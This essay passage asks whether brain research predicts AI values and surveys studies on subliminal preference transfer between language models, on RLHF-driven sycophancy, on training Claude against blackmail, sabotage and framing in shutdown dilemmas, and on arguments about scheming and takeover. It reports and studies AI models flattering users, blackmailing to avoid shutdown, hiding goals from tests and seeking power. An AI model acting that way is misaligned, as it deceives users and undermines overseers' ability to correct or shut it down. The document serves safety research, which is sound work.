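In the older experiments, receptors in reward-related areas may have affected the voles' attachments indirectly, by making a partner's company rewarding or by linking the rewards of mating to one animal's smell. If so, the receptors change the rewards or what the vole learns from them, and a robot with the same rewards and learning rule should bond without any hormone. We would expect the 2023 result if several chemical routes can lead to the same kind of learning. The result doesn't establish this, because nobody measured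 the voles' learning algorithms, and the edited voles may have bonded in some different way.

### Compulsive gambling and dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that release dopamine. Many patients take dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors, and some of them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. Of those on an agonist, 17.1% had at least one such problem, compared with 6.9% of the others. A survey alone can't show that the drugs are responsible, but the behaviour often starts after a patient begins taking an agonist and fades when the dose falls. People who take the same drugs for restless legs can develop the same problems, so Parkinson's disease is not the whole explanation.

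Changes in learning could explain much of this. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2004 that Parkinson's patients on dopamine medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, and that patients off medication did the opposite. In 2010 Valerie Voon and colleagues found that agonists increased learning from gains in patients prone to compulsive behaviour.

Suppose each play of a slot machine has a 5% chance of gaining 9 points and a 95% chance of losing 1. On average, a play loses half a point. With separate learning rates $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ for good and bad surprises, as in distributional reinforcement learning, a learner settles on the value $V$ for which

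$$0.05\,\alpha_+(9 - V) = 0.95\,\alpha_-(V + 1)$$

If the rates are equal, $V$ is −0.5 and the learner stops playing. If the learner corrects three times as strongly for good surprises as for bad ones, $V$ is about 0.36 and it keeps playing. A computer program with these learning rates would do the same. On this account, the drug's chemistry affects gambling only by changing a learning rate in the algorithm.

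We could check this by measuring how patients learn and then comparing patients who learn alike. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | On an agonist | Not on an agonist |
|---|---|---|
| Learns little from losses | 16 of 80 gamble | 4 of 20 gamble |
| Learns normally from losses | 1 of 20 gambles | 4 of 80 gamble |
| All patients | 17 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

Gambling is about twice as common among patients on the drug. But within each row the proportion who gamble is the same in both columns, 20% in the first row and 5% in the second. Once we know how a patient learns, knowing whether they take the drug doesn't help us predict whether they gamble, so the style of learning screens off the drug. If patients on the drug still gambled more than patients who learned the same way without it, the drug would have to affect gambling in some other way as well.

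It is also uncertain whether these patients' values change at all. A retired teacher who loses her savings at a casino may be ashamed the whole time, and may lose interest in gambling soon after her doctor lowers the dose. The process that selects her actions has clearly changed, but her lasting concerns, such as leaving money to her grandchildren, may be the same as before.

### Blindness and missing hemispheres

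Pope thinks that the process that forms human values is fairly robust to large changes in the brain and its input. In the AXRP interview, he cited the ordinary morals of people born blind, and people who have had only one brain hemisphere since soon after birth, who he said behave much like everyone else. He argued that evolution can't have prepared people for either condition, since most blind people probably died young in ancestral times and evolution could not select for living with one hemisphere.

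Pope named no studies for either claim, and the best-known research measures other things. Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2009 that people blind from birth use much the same brain regions as sighted people when they reason about what others believe. That ability is relevant to morality, but it isn't evidence of moral values, since a swindler needs it too. In 2019, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere to childhood surgery for severe epilepsy, and found that their remaining brain networks were organized much like those of other people. But these six were unusually capable. Many people who have this operation have weakness on one side of the body and lose half their field of vision, and some need lifelong care, so "much like everyone else" overstates how similar their behaviour is, though it may still be true of what they care about.

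Even if Pope is right about both blind people and people who have had a hemisphere removed, only the второй group provides much evidence about hardware. Blindness mainly changes the data a brain learns from. If blind and sighted people have similar values, then vision is not essential for acquiring them, but they all have human brains and human rewards. Removing a hemisphere changes the hardware itself, so a child who grows up kind and sociable afterwards is good evidence that no particular half of the cortex is necessary for kindness.

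Removing a hemisphere is a much less radical change than replacing cells with chips. The remaining hemisphere has the same kinds of neurons and chemical signals as before, and surgeons leave the hypothalamus and brainstem in place. On Byrnes's theory, those regions supply the innate rewards, so he too would expect a child who has this surgery to develop ordinary values.

Smaller injuries can do more damage to values. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes, but they lied, stole, showed little remorse and reasoned poorly about moral problems. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that which part of the brain is missing can matter more than how much, perhaps because some parts are harder to replace.

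### Subliminal learning

Experiments on neural networks allow much better control. In subliminal learning, one language model passes a preference to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Their basic experiment works like this:

1. They instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of random-looking numbers.
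3. A filter removes anything that isn't a plain list of numbers.
4. Another copy of the original model, the student, trains on these lists without seeing the instruction.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano chose owls about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that students also bring up owls in answers to everyday questions.

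When Cloud and colleagues used different models as teacher and student, the preference usually failed to transfer. It did transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently began training from the same weights. This suggested that a seemingly trivial detail, the random numbers a network starts with, could determine whether it acquires a preference.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, put its core in one formula. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared starting point, and let $J$ be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. A student that starts from the same point and takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs moves in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's own change, we multiply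 the two together:

$$\Delta^{\top}\big(J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher took one small step towards liking owls, the student's step will either make it like owls slightly more or leave it unchanged, whatever outputs it is copying. Zhang and Chen stress that this holds only near the shared start. Real training takes many steps, and if the teacher has moved far from that start, the student may learn to match its outputs in a different way.

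A small example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose two networks each have two internal units. Each unit starts with a strength of 1, and training can change only these strengths. In network A, the first unit controls both the number output and the owl output. In network B, the first unit controls the number output and the second controls the owl output.

| | Number output | Owl output |
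|---|---|---|
| Either network before training | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher: a copy of A, trained to like owls | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A after matching the teacher's numbers | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B after matching the teacher's numbers | 1.1 | 1 |

A and B behave identically at first, learn by the same rule and train on the same data, but only A's preference for owls grows, because in A the numbers and owls happen to share a unit. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation for language models, in which the student must share whatever structures in the teacher turn a bias into a shift in the numbers it produces.

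Later work shows that a shared start helps but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured those students' median gain in percentage points.

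| What teacher and student share | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: typical gain | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: typical gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training text only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The Pythia models all read the same text, so for them "training text" means the order in which they read it. For OLMo, it means the collection of text itself. Shared starting weights clearly help preferences pass between Pythia models. Between OLMo models, reading the same text seems to help at least as much. Preferences even passed between the two families, which have different architectures, in 14% of runs.

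The information the student learns from also matters. In a second set-up, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher gave a probability for each possible next token. All the students that Tang and colleagues compared across these four conditions then gained some of the preference, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Part of the explanation is probably mundane, since a teacher that likes bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability. In a related experiment, leaving animal names out of the comparison sharply reduced the transfer. Still, richer information from the teacher seems able to make up for a different starting point.

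### Seeds, optimizers and architectures

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studied how much the seed can affect a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. A student network with the same starting weights as its teacher was trained only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of pure noise. It still recognized 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Across 100 seeds, its accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%.

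They then repeated the training but removed the part of each correction that would also have improved digit recognition. This part was tiny because the two directions were almost at right angles. Accuracy fell to 10%, but the student's progress in matching the three outputs looked the same. Digit recognition is an ability, not a value, but the experiment shows that two students can do equally well at their training task and differ greatly in what else they learn.

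An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for every weight, while Adam, a popular alternative, adjusts the step size for each weight. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that students trained with either optimizer matched the teacher's numbers about equally well, but only those trained with Adam acquired the animal preference. With plain gradient descent, very large corrections to a few weights seemed to drown out the weak signal that carried the preference. However, in Pythia, Tang and colleagues got the preference to transfer with plain gradient descent by using much larger steps.

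A similar dispute concerns LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's capacity depends on its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, replied that the first study had used one step size throughout. With a suitable step size for each rank and enough data, Feng found transfer at every rank and in full training, though full training needed up to a million examples. Training on 10,000 examples 40 times was less effective than training on 25,800 examples twice.

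So badly chosen settings partly caused some of the apparent effects of the optimizer and the rank, but other effects are harder to attribute to them. Nief and colleagues trained student models to prefer wolves while the prompt identified the model as ChatGPT. At one rank, 98% of the answers mentioned wolves with that prompt, but only 1% did when the prompt identified the model as Qwen. This preference is a poor example of a lasting value because it depended so heavily on the name in the prompt.

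Architecture can matter as well. Zhang and Chen trained image classifiers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained student models to copy only the classifiers' answers about handwritten digits. Small convolutional networks passed on almost none of the confusion, a narrow network of a simpler type passed on about 41%, and a simulated quantum network passed on about 95%. Language models also vary in susceptibility to the same procedure. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for a particular letter in multiple-choice questions transferred in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

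Starting weights, seeds and optimizers are numbers and rules in a program, not physical things like chips or cells. If engineers copied all of them to a different make of chip, they would expect nearly the same student, apart from small rounding differences. So once the program is fully described, knowing which chip it ran on adds almost nothing to a prediction of how the student will turn out. Knowing the starting weights does improve the prediction if the description is shorter, such as "a network that learns by gradient descent to copy a teacher's numbers". People who compare brains with networks nearly always use these shorter descriptions.

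### Whether the levels can be separated in brains

We can distinguish a computer's program from the chip that runs it, but several critics doubt that we can make the same distinction in a brain.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that evolution has tangled the brain's signalling with its metabolism. ATP, which cells use to store energy, also acts as a signal between them. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads between cells without passing through synapses, and dopamine affects blood flow as well as learning. Astrocytes, long regarded as mere support for neurons, can directly control some of a fruit fly's behaviour, including its startle response.

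These facts complicate a familiar thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Many philosophers think she would carry on talking as before. Cao argues that a real neuron's inputs and outputs include many chemicals, and that a neuron also changes itself as it works, which affects its later responses. A chip that did all of this at the right speed might have to be very like a neuron. Simulating the chemistry instead would be hard, because it takes an enormous amount of computing to simulate even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond.

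Cao accepts that mental states depend on function, but argues that the brain's functions are so intricate that few other materials could perform them. In terms of the test, function may screen off material, but perhaps only when we describe the function in so much detail that only a brain fits the description. She is more optimistic about narrow abilities such as recognizing objects, where artificial networks have had striking success. Motivation seems harder to reproduce, since hunger, fatigue and mood affect so much of it.

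Other philosophers think the details may matter less. Cao mentions Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett, who argue that different parts can compensate for one another's differences and still perform the same function, as may have happened in the edited voles. She also quotes Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares a brain to a tornado that keeps its shape while the air in it constantly changes. Chirimuuta thinks living cells could be crucial to the brain's functions even though different arrangements of them can perform those functions. Her view extends to machines only if something other than living cells could perform the same functions.

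The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru go further than Cao with their theory of biological computationalism. They argue that brains combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes, such as shifting voltages, and that processes at small and large scales constantly shape one another. Energy limits influence all of these processes. On their view, no algorithm can be separated from the brain and run elsewhere, because the brain's physical organization is itself the computation. Their theory is about consciousness, and they allow that a new kind of machine might compute in this way. Chandaria and colleagues treat theories that depend on a particular material as limits on what can realize a function, not as a separate level. A similar approach would work for motivation.

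Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, objects to the scheme mainly as a guide to research. He grants that it has worked for easy problems. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress worked out how a brain could locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, long before anyone found circuits that do this. But Marr's own algorithms for vision were dead ends, and computers learned to recognize objects only when engineers trained large networks on large amounts of data. Neuroscientists discovered grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are, by recording from brains rather than by analysing the problem of navigation. Pillow quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who pointed out that if the connections in a brain are the computation, then Marr was wrong to treat algorithm and implementation as separate problems.

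Máté Lengyel defended the levels in a companion article, after he and Pillow had debated them at a Cambridge meeting on Marr's work. Defenders can answer that the levels are different questions about one system, and that we can ask different questions about things we can't physically separate. A violinist's phrasing depends on her bow at every moment, but we can still ask what melody she is playing. Pillow may be right that neuroscientists should often begin with data, but this concerns the order in which to investigate the levels. There could still be an algorithm that, once found, screens off most of the biology. The objection from Cao, and from Milinkovic and Aru, is more serious for the computational-level reply, because they doubt that a short enough algorithm exists.

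### Redescribing a detail as part of the algorithm

A defender of the reply can answer nearly all of these cases by describing the troublesome detail one level up. The position of a vole's receptors becomes part of its reward function, the effect of a dopamine agonist becomes a change in two learning rates, and starting weights become the algorithm's initial state. If ATP carries signals, it becomes another variable in the algorithm.

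Often this is the right response. Marr's levels don't come with labels attached, and researchers regularly find that something they had dismissed as plumbing is part of the procedure. But if the defender may add any detail that turns out to matter, the test can never fail. Suppose the algorithm $A$ already includes the detail $D$. Then knowing $A$ means knowing $D$, and

$$P(\text{values} \mid A, D) = P(\text{values} \mid A)$$

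is true by definition. A list of every molecule in a man's brain screens off every molecule in his brain, and this tells us nothing about whether a machine could share his values.

Each addition also makes it less likely that brains and networks have the same algorithm, which is another premise of the strong version. The digit experiment shows this on a small scale. The description "Match three meaningless outputs from the teacher's starting weights" fits all 100 runs, but predicting 55% accuracy from it would have been off by as much as 29 percentage points. If we add the exact starting weights, the noise images and the order in which the student saw them, we can predict the accuracy almost perfectly, but the description now fits only one run. A description that fits only one learner gives us no evidence about any other, which is a new form of Kim's worry about jade.

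The redescription is informative if we can support it with evidence other than the behaviour it is meant to explain, and if physically different systems could satisfy it. The learning rates meet both conditions. Psychologists can estimate them from a simple game with symbols before asking whether a patient gambles, and a programmer can give the same rates to a machine and see whether it overvalues slot machines. The claim that "the drug switches on the patient's gambling algorithm" meets neither condition, because the only evidence for the algorithm is that the patient gambles.

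Researchers can record a network's starting weights before training and copy them to any suitable computer, so it is reasonable to treat them as part of the algorithm when comparing two networks. Treating them this way doesn't help when comparing a network such as GPT-4.1 nano with a child, because the child doesn't start with the network's weights.

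## Which level of description each alignment claim needs

How much detail a description of a model needs depends on the claim it has to support. You can measure how often a model misspells customers' names without knowing its starting weights, but those weights may matter a good deal for predicting whether it will stay honest through another month of training.

| Claim | Description that can be enough | Description that is not enough |
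|---|---|---|
| The model usually behaves well in familiar conditions | Its measured behaviour | The training problem alone |
| It will behave well in new conditions | The learned system's algorithm | The training problem, or good behaviour during training |
| Its good behaviour does not conceal another goal | The learned system's algorithm, confirmed by interventions | Behaviour, or a bare list of weights |
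| A training method that works on people will work on it | The learning algorithm, rewards and starting point, for both | A shared problem |
| A disposition will survive further training | The learning algorithm, the new rewards and the model's present weights | Present behaviour |

Claims about behavior in familiar conditions require the least knowledge of a system's internals. If a shop's AI assistant gets 12 refunds wrong in a random sample of 1,000, its error rate is probably close to 1.2%, however it works. But a low average error rate can include a high error rate in rare cases. If one case in 50 is unusual, an assistant that errs in 1% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones has an overall error rate of only 1.8%.

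Goal misgeneralization shows why knowing the problem an agent was trained on is not enough to predict its behavior in new conditions. Someone who knew that a CoinRun agent's algorithm takes it to the far wall could predict what it will do when the coin moves. One can also test the agent in new conditions, but only in those that somebody has thought of.

Concealment is harder to rule out by testing. Let $C$ mean that a model conceals another goal, $S$ that it is sincere, and $B$ the behaviour we have seen. By Bayes' rule,

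$$\frac{P(C \mid B)}{P(S \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid C)}{P(B \mid S)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(S)}$$

If a concealing model would pass every test as reliably as a sincere one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand passed tests don't change the odds that a model is sincere. Real models slip up, so tests provide some evidence, but less as models get better at recognizing them. Evidence about the algorithm, such as results from the interventions used to test for causal abstraction, can distinguish two models that behave alike. In principle, a complete list of a model's weights would be enough to determine whether it is sincere, but nobody knows how to do this.

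Whether a disposition survives further training depends on the weights, because those are what the training changes. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them identical alignment training, and found that the models could adopt different values. If weights count as implementation, as Ku and colleagues' scheme suggests, the implementation level matters most for this claim. If implementation means only chips, that level hardly matters for this claim or the others.

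The computational-level reply most needs to support the remaining claim in the table, which is about carrying a method over from people to models.

### Approval in people and in models

A common inference is that models trained on approval will come to seek it, because people rewarded with approval do. The claim about people is only a rough generalization, since some children who hear constant praise stop caring about it. If it is true, though, the inference implies that training on approval will make models sycophantic, meaning that they will flatter users and endorse even their false beliefs.

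"Earn approval" describes both a boy's problem and a model's, but the two problems differ. A boy has to keep the goodwill of the same few people for years, and they may find out next week that he lied to them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to a question and choose the one they prefer. The model has to produce the kind of answers they choose, but it doesn't have to go on living with the raters afterward.

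The learning algorithms partly match. The boy's brain probably learns from prediction errors. In RLHF, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices, and training then makes answers with high scores more likely. But developers do this late, after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

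The rewards differ more. A parent's smile may be rewarding to the boy whatever he did to earn it. A reward model scores a particular answer, and raters may prefer an answer because it is correct, polite or short. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

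$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, and that all endorsements get one score and all corrections another. If endorsements score higher and $\beta$ times the difference is 0.69, the odds of endorsement double from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, so the rate rises to 33%. If corrections score higher by the same amount, it falls to 11%. This is the Price equation again, with $\omega$ equal to the exponential factor divided by its average.

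Even if raters usually prefer agreement, the scores need not favour it. In the standard reward model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user, and in the tenth only 1% do, because the mistake is glaring. The average log-odds are

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09$$

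so corrections score slightly higher on average. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement at all. It can seem kinder, and raters may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers.

Some physical details could still matter, such as whatever makes praise and company pleasant to the boy. By the screening-off test, the model's starting weights matter much more than the chip. A small push from training changes a model's rate of endorsement in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its rate beforehand. This product is 0.16 for a model that endorses 20% of mistakes but about 0.01 for one that endorses 1%, so the same push has much less effect on a model that rarely endorses mistakes.

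After these checks, the inference supports only a weaker prediction. Training on approval should make a model more sycophantic where the scores favour agreement, and the size of the increase should depend on how sycophantic the model already was.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Shapira and colleagues tested the part about scores. For each of many questions in which a user expressed a false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the other questions, where corrections scored higher, it made sycophancy rarer. The direction of the effect could therefore be predicted from the scores.

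The original inference also implies something about timing, namely that sycophancy should appear when approval training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. These are the averages over the three models:

| Test | After learning to predict text | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
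|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or shields the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised it in only four of the nine comparisons between a model and a test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase doesn't fit the idea that sycophancy comes from rewarding approval, because it followed a final stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. After that stage, OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions nearly 12 points more often.

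Approval may still have contributed indirectly. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already been preference-trained, so the small models could have picked up an approval-seeking style by imitation. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three model families, preferred answers activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more than rejected ones did, which fits Shapira and colleagues' account. But fine-tuning data activated the direction about as strongly on average, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

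Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a claim to the prompt, such as a professor's statement that the answer was B. Even models that had only learned to predict text gave weight to such claims, and generally gave more to a professor than to a stranger who was nearly always wrong. In ten comparisons of this kind, repeated across models and question sets, the sources ranked the same way before and after later training in 196 of 200 cases.

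The results were different when a user objected in conversation. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text-prediction models mostly kept their answers, but the released models abandoned more than half of the right answers they had held loosely, and most of these models also gave up some they had held firmly. The tendency to give way was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

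Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. They measure, in log-odds, how far a model's own answer leads the suggested one and how much of that lead the suggestion removes. A suggestion that removes 3 points changes the answer of a model with a lead of 2, but not one with a lead of 6. The second model looks more independent even though the suggestion moved it just as far. Later training greatly increased these leads, so a fall in changed answers did not mean that models were giving users' claims less weight.

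Yang and colleagues found that text-prediction models gave up 59–78% of their correct answers when a user argued, whereas Yao and colleagues found that such models mostly kept their answers after a bare objection. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals and had another model judge free-form replies, while Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters directly.

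The human analogy was useful for suggesting a danger and a mechanism, and the mechanism is real where scores favour agreement. But when researchers compared copies of these open models from successive stages of training, they found that the mechanism explains only a modest part of the sycophancy and that imitation explains more. A better analogy might be a girl who learns to say "what a lovely haircut" because the adults around her say it, before anyone has praised her for it, though the researchers did not need this analogy to reach their result.

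These tests also don't establish that the models want approval. A model might change its answer because it seeks approval, because agreement is common in its training text, or because it takes the user's objection as evidence. The last explanation fits the cases of the professor and the stranger quite well, but it fits less well when a model gives up answers it held firmly as readily as those it held loosely, as several did once the user named an alternative.

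Developers can often reduce a failure without settling such questions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed training methods, tried them on a model and kept what improved its scores. The best methods significantly reduced ten failures, including sycophancy, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had not used. For a measurable failure, trial and error on the model may be more useful than an analogy with people.

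### Teaching reasons

Trial and error can also produce a model that does well only on the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In others, it is tempted to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour still consisted of ordinary chats. That had been enough for earlier models that people mostly chatted with, but not for models that acted on their own.

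The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. The results depended heavily on what else the examples contained:

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
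| More near-copies with such reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the AI advises a person who faces a temptation, and explains its advice, rather than facing one itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on this advice produced the same improvement as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit, but they report that training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

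The quality of the explanations seems to have been crucial. Claude wrote the advice, then revised each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs had a similar effect, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted when the researchers then trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning, which is direct evidence about whether a disposition survives further training. However, they used tasks meant to make the model harmless, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it.

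The near-copies with and without reasoning showed the same good actions, so a list of situations and correct responses would not distinguish them. To predict which training would work, one has to mention the reasons. This favours describing a model's values closer to the algorithmic level, in terms of the considerations that lead to a choice. But Kutasov and colleagues did not look inside the models for such considerations. By reasoning they mean the explanation a user can read, and a model's explanations and actions could both improve without one causing the other.

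They also noticed that the values a model showed depended partly on whether the prompt referred to Claude. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The description "the model values honesty" may therefore be too coarse if the honesty belongs partly to a character that the model does not always play.

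### How much of the mechanism one has to know

A complete account of what happens inside a network might settle such questions, and Anthropic's interpretability team pursued one for years. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because researchers increasingly need to understand misbehaviour and catch it as it happens. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

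A complete account is also hard to reach, partly because networks pack many features into limited space. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even a perfect list of a network's features would not let us read its connections like a program. Two features that never occur together can be strongly connected just because they share space. For example, a reader who found a strong connection between "funeral" and "discount" in the weights might wrongly infer a callous motive, even though the model never uses that connection.

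Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training carried over and some did not, but given Lindsey's report, their advice data should not be taken as typical. If a trait such as kindness appears in one context and not in another, a description of the model's values has to include the contexts, much as shard theorists would expect.

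Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more of its thinking. Lindsey's team is still looking inside models, and is seeking descriptions at several levels of abstraction, including translations of internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, though they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. A partial description of the right states would help more in detecting a concealed goal than a complete list of connections that nobody can interpret.

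### How human-like safe motives need to be

So far the question has been how well we can predict a model's motives from ours. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, asked in a December 2025 talk how human-like an AI's motives need to be for it to be safe. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose central argument he reconstructs roughly as follows:

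1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training.
2. The world that such an AI would like best is one that people would find worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and create the world it likes best.
4. Therefore, if we build superintelligence with current methods, it will create a worthless world.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the first premise, because models learn human concepts from human writing, and those concepts could shape their motives. But he finds the premise plausible and mainly objects that the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument assumes that the AI will become an all-powerful ruler, so that any flaw in its values is fatal. Few people would trust a human with that position either. Developers mostly try to build an assistant that follows instructions in safe ways. Such an AI might refuse an immoral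 order, but it would not resist being retrained or shut down. Researchers often call this corrigibility.

An AI with strange motives could meet this standard. Calling its motives alien means that it will behave oddly in some unfamiliar situations. A catastrophe would require it to seek power in the situations that matter. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier that someone can trick into labelling a gorilla a school bus. The classifier clearly processes images differently from people, but it still handles most new photographs well.

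Carlsmith's audience raised several difficulties, and he conceded part of each. One was that a scheming AI would behave well on purpose during tests, so studies of how models generalize would be misleading. Carlsmith agrees that developers would first have to rule out scheming by other means. Another was that if AI improved very suddenly, the AI that people had tested would not be the one that got the chance to take over. He hopes that developers can test a system at a fixed level of ability and only then give it more freedom, without changing that level.

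Another questioner pointed out that a powerful AI may search through a vast number of plans. Two people with nearly the same values agree about ordinary choices but could disagree badly about the strangest option that either could find. Carlsmith replied that a safe AI could reject certain actions without searching for the most honest or most obedient one, as an honest woman refuses to lie without trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. Someone with a slightly different idea of honesty might be just as safe to deal with. He admits that an AI with long-term aims might look for ways around its prohibitions, and that the prohibitions would have to cover enough of the alternatives to prevent this.

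This last problem seems the most serious, because it grows with ability and doesn't depend on whether the AI's motives are alien. Almost any long-term aim gives an AI some reason to avoid being shut down. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that no model had yet concluded that its values were alien and that it should therefore take over. That is reasonable evidence about the models of 2025, but such evidence weakens as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

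If Carlsmith is right, part of the dispute over brains and networks matters less. Whether an AI reliably refuses to seize power, and whether it is hiding something, are questions about the learned system's algorithm, and a reliable refusal would be enough even if it came about in an inhuman way. Similarity to people matters more to those who want an AI to share human values closely enough to act without supervision, as Pope does when he proposes to reproduce the process that forms those values.

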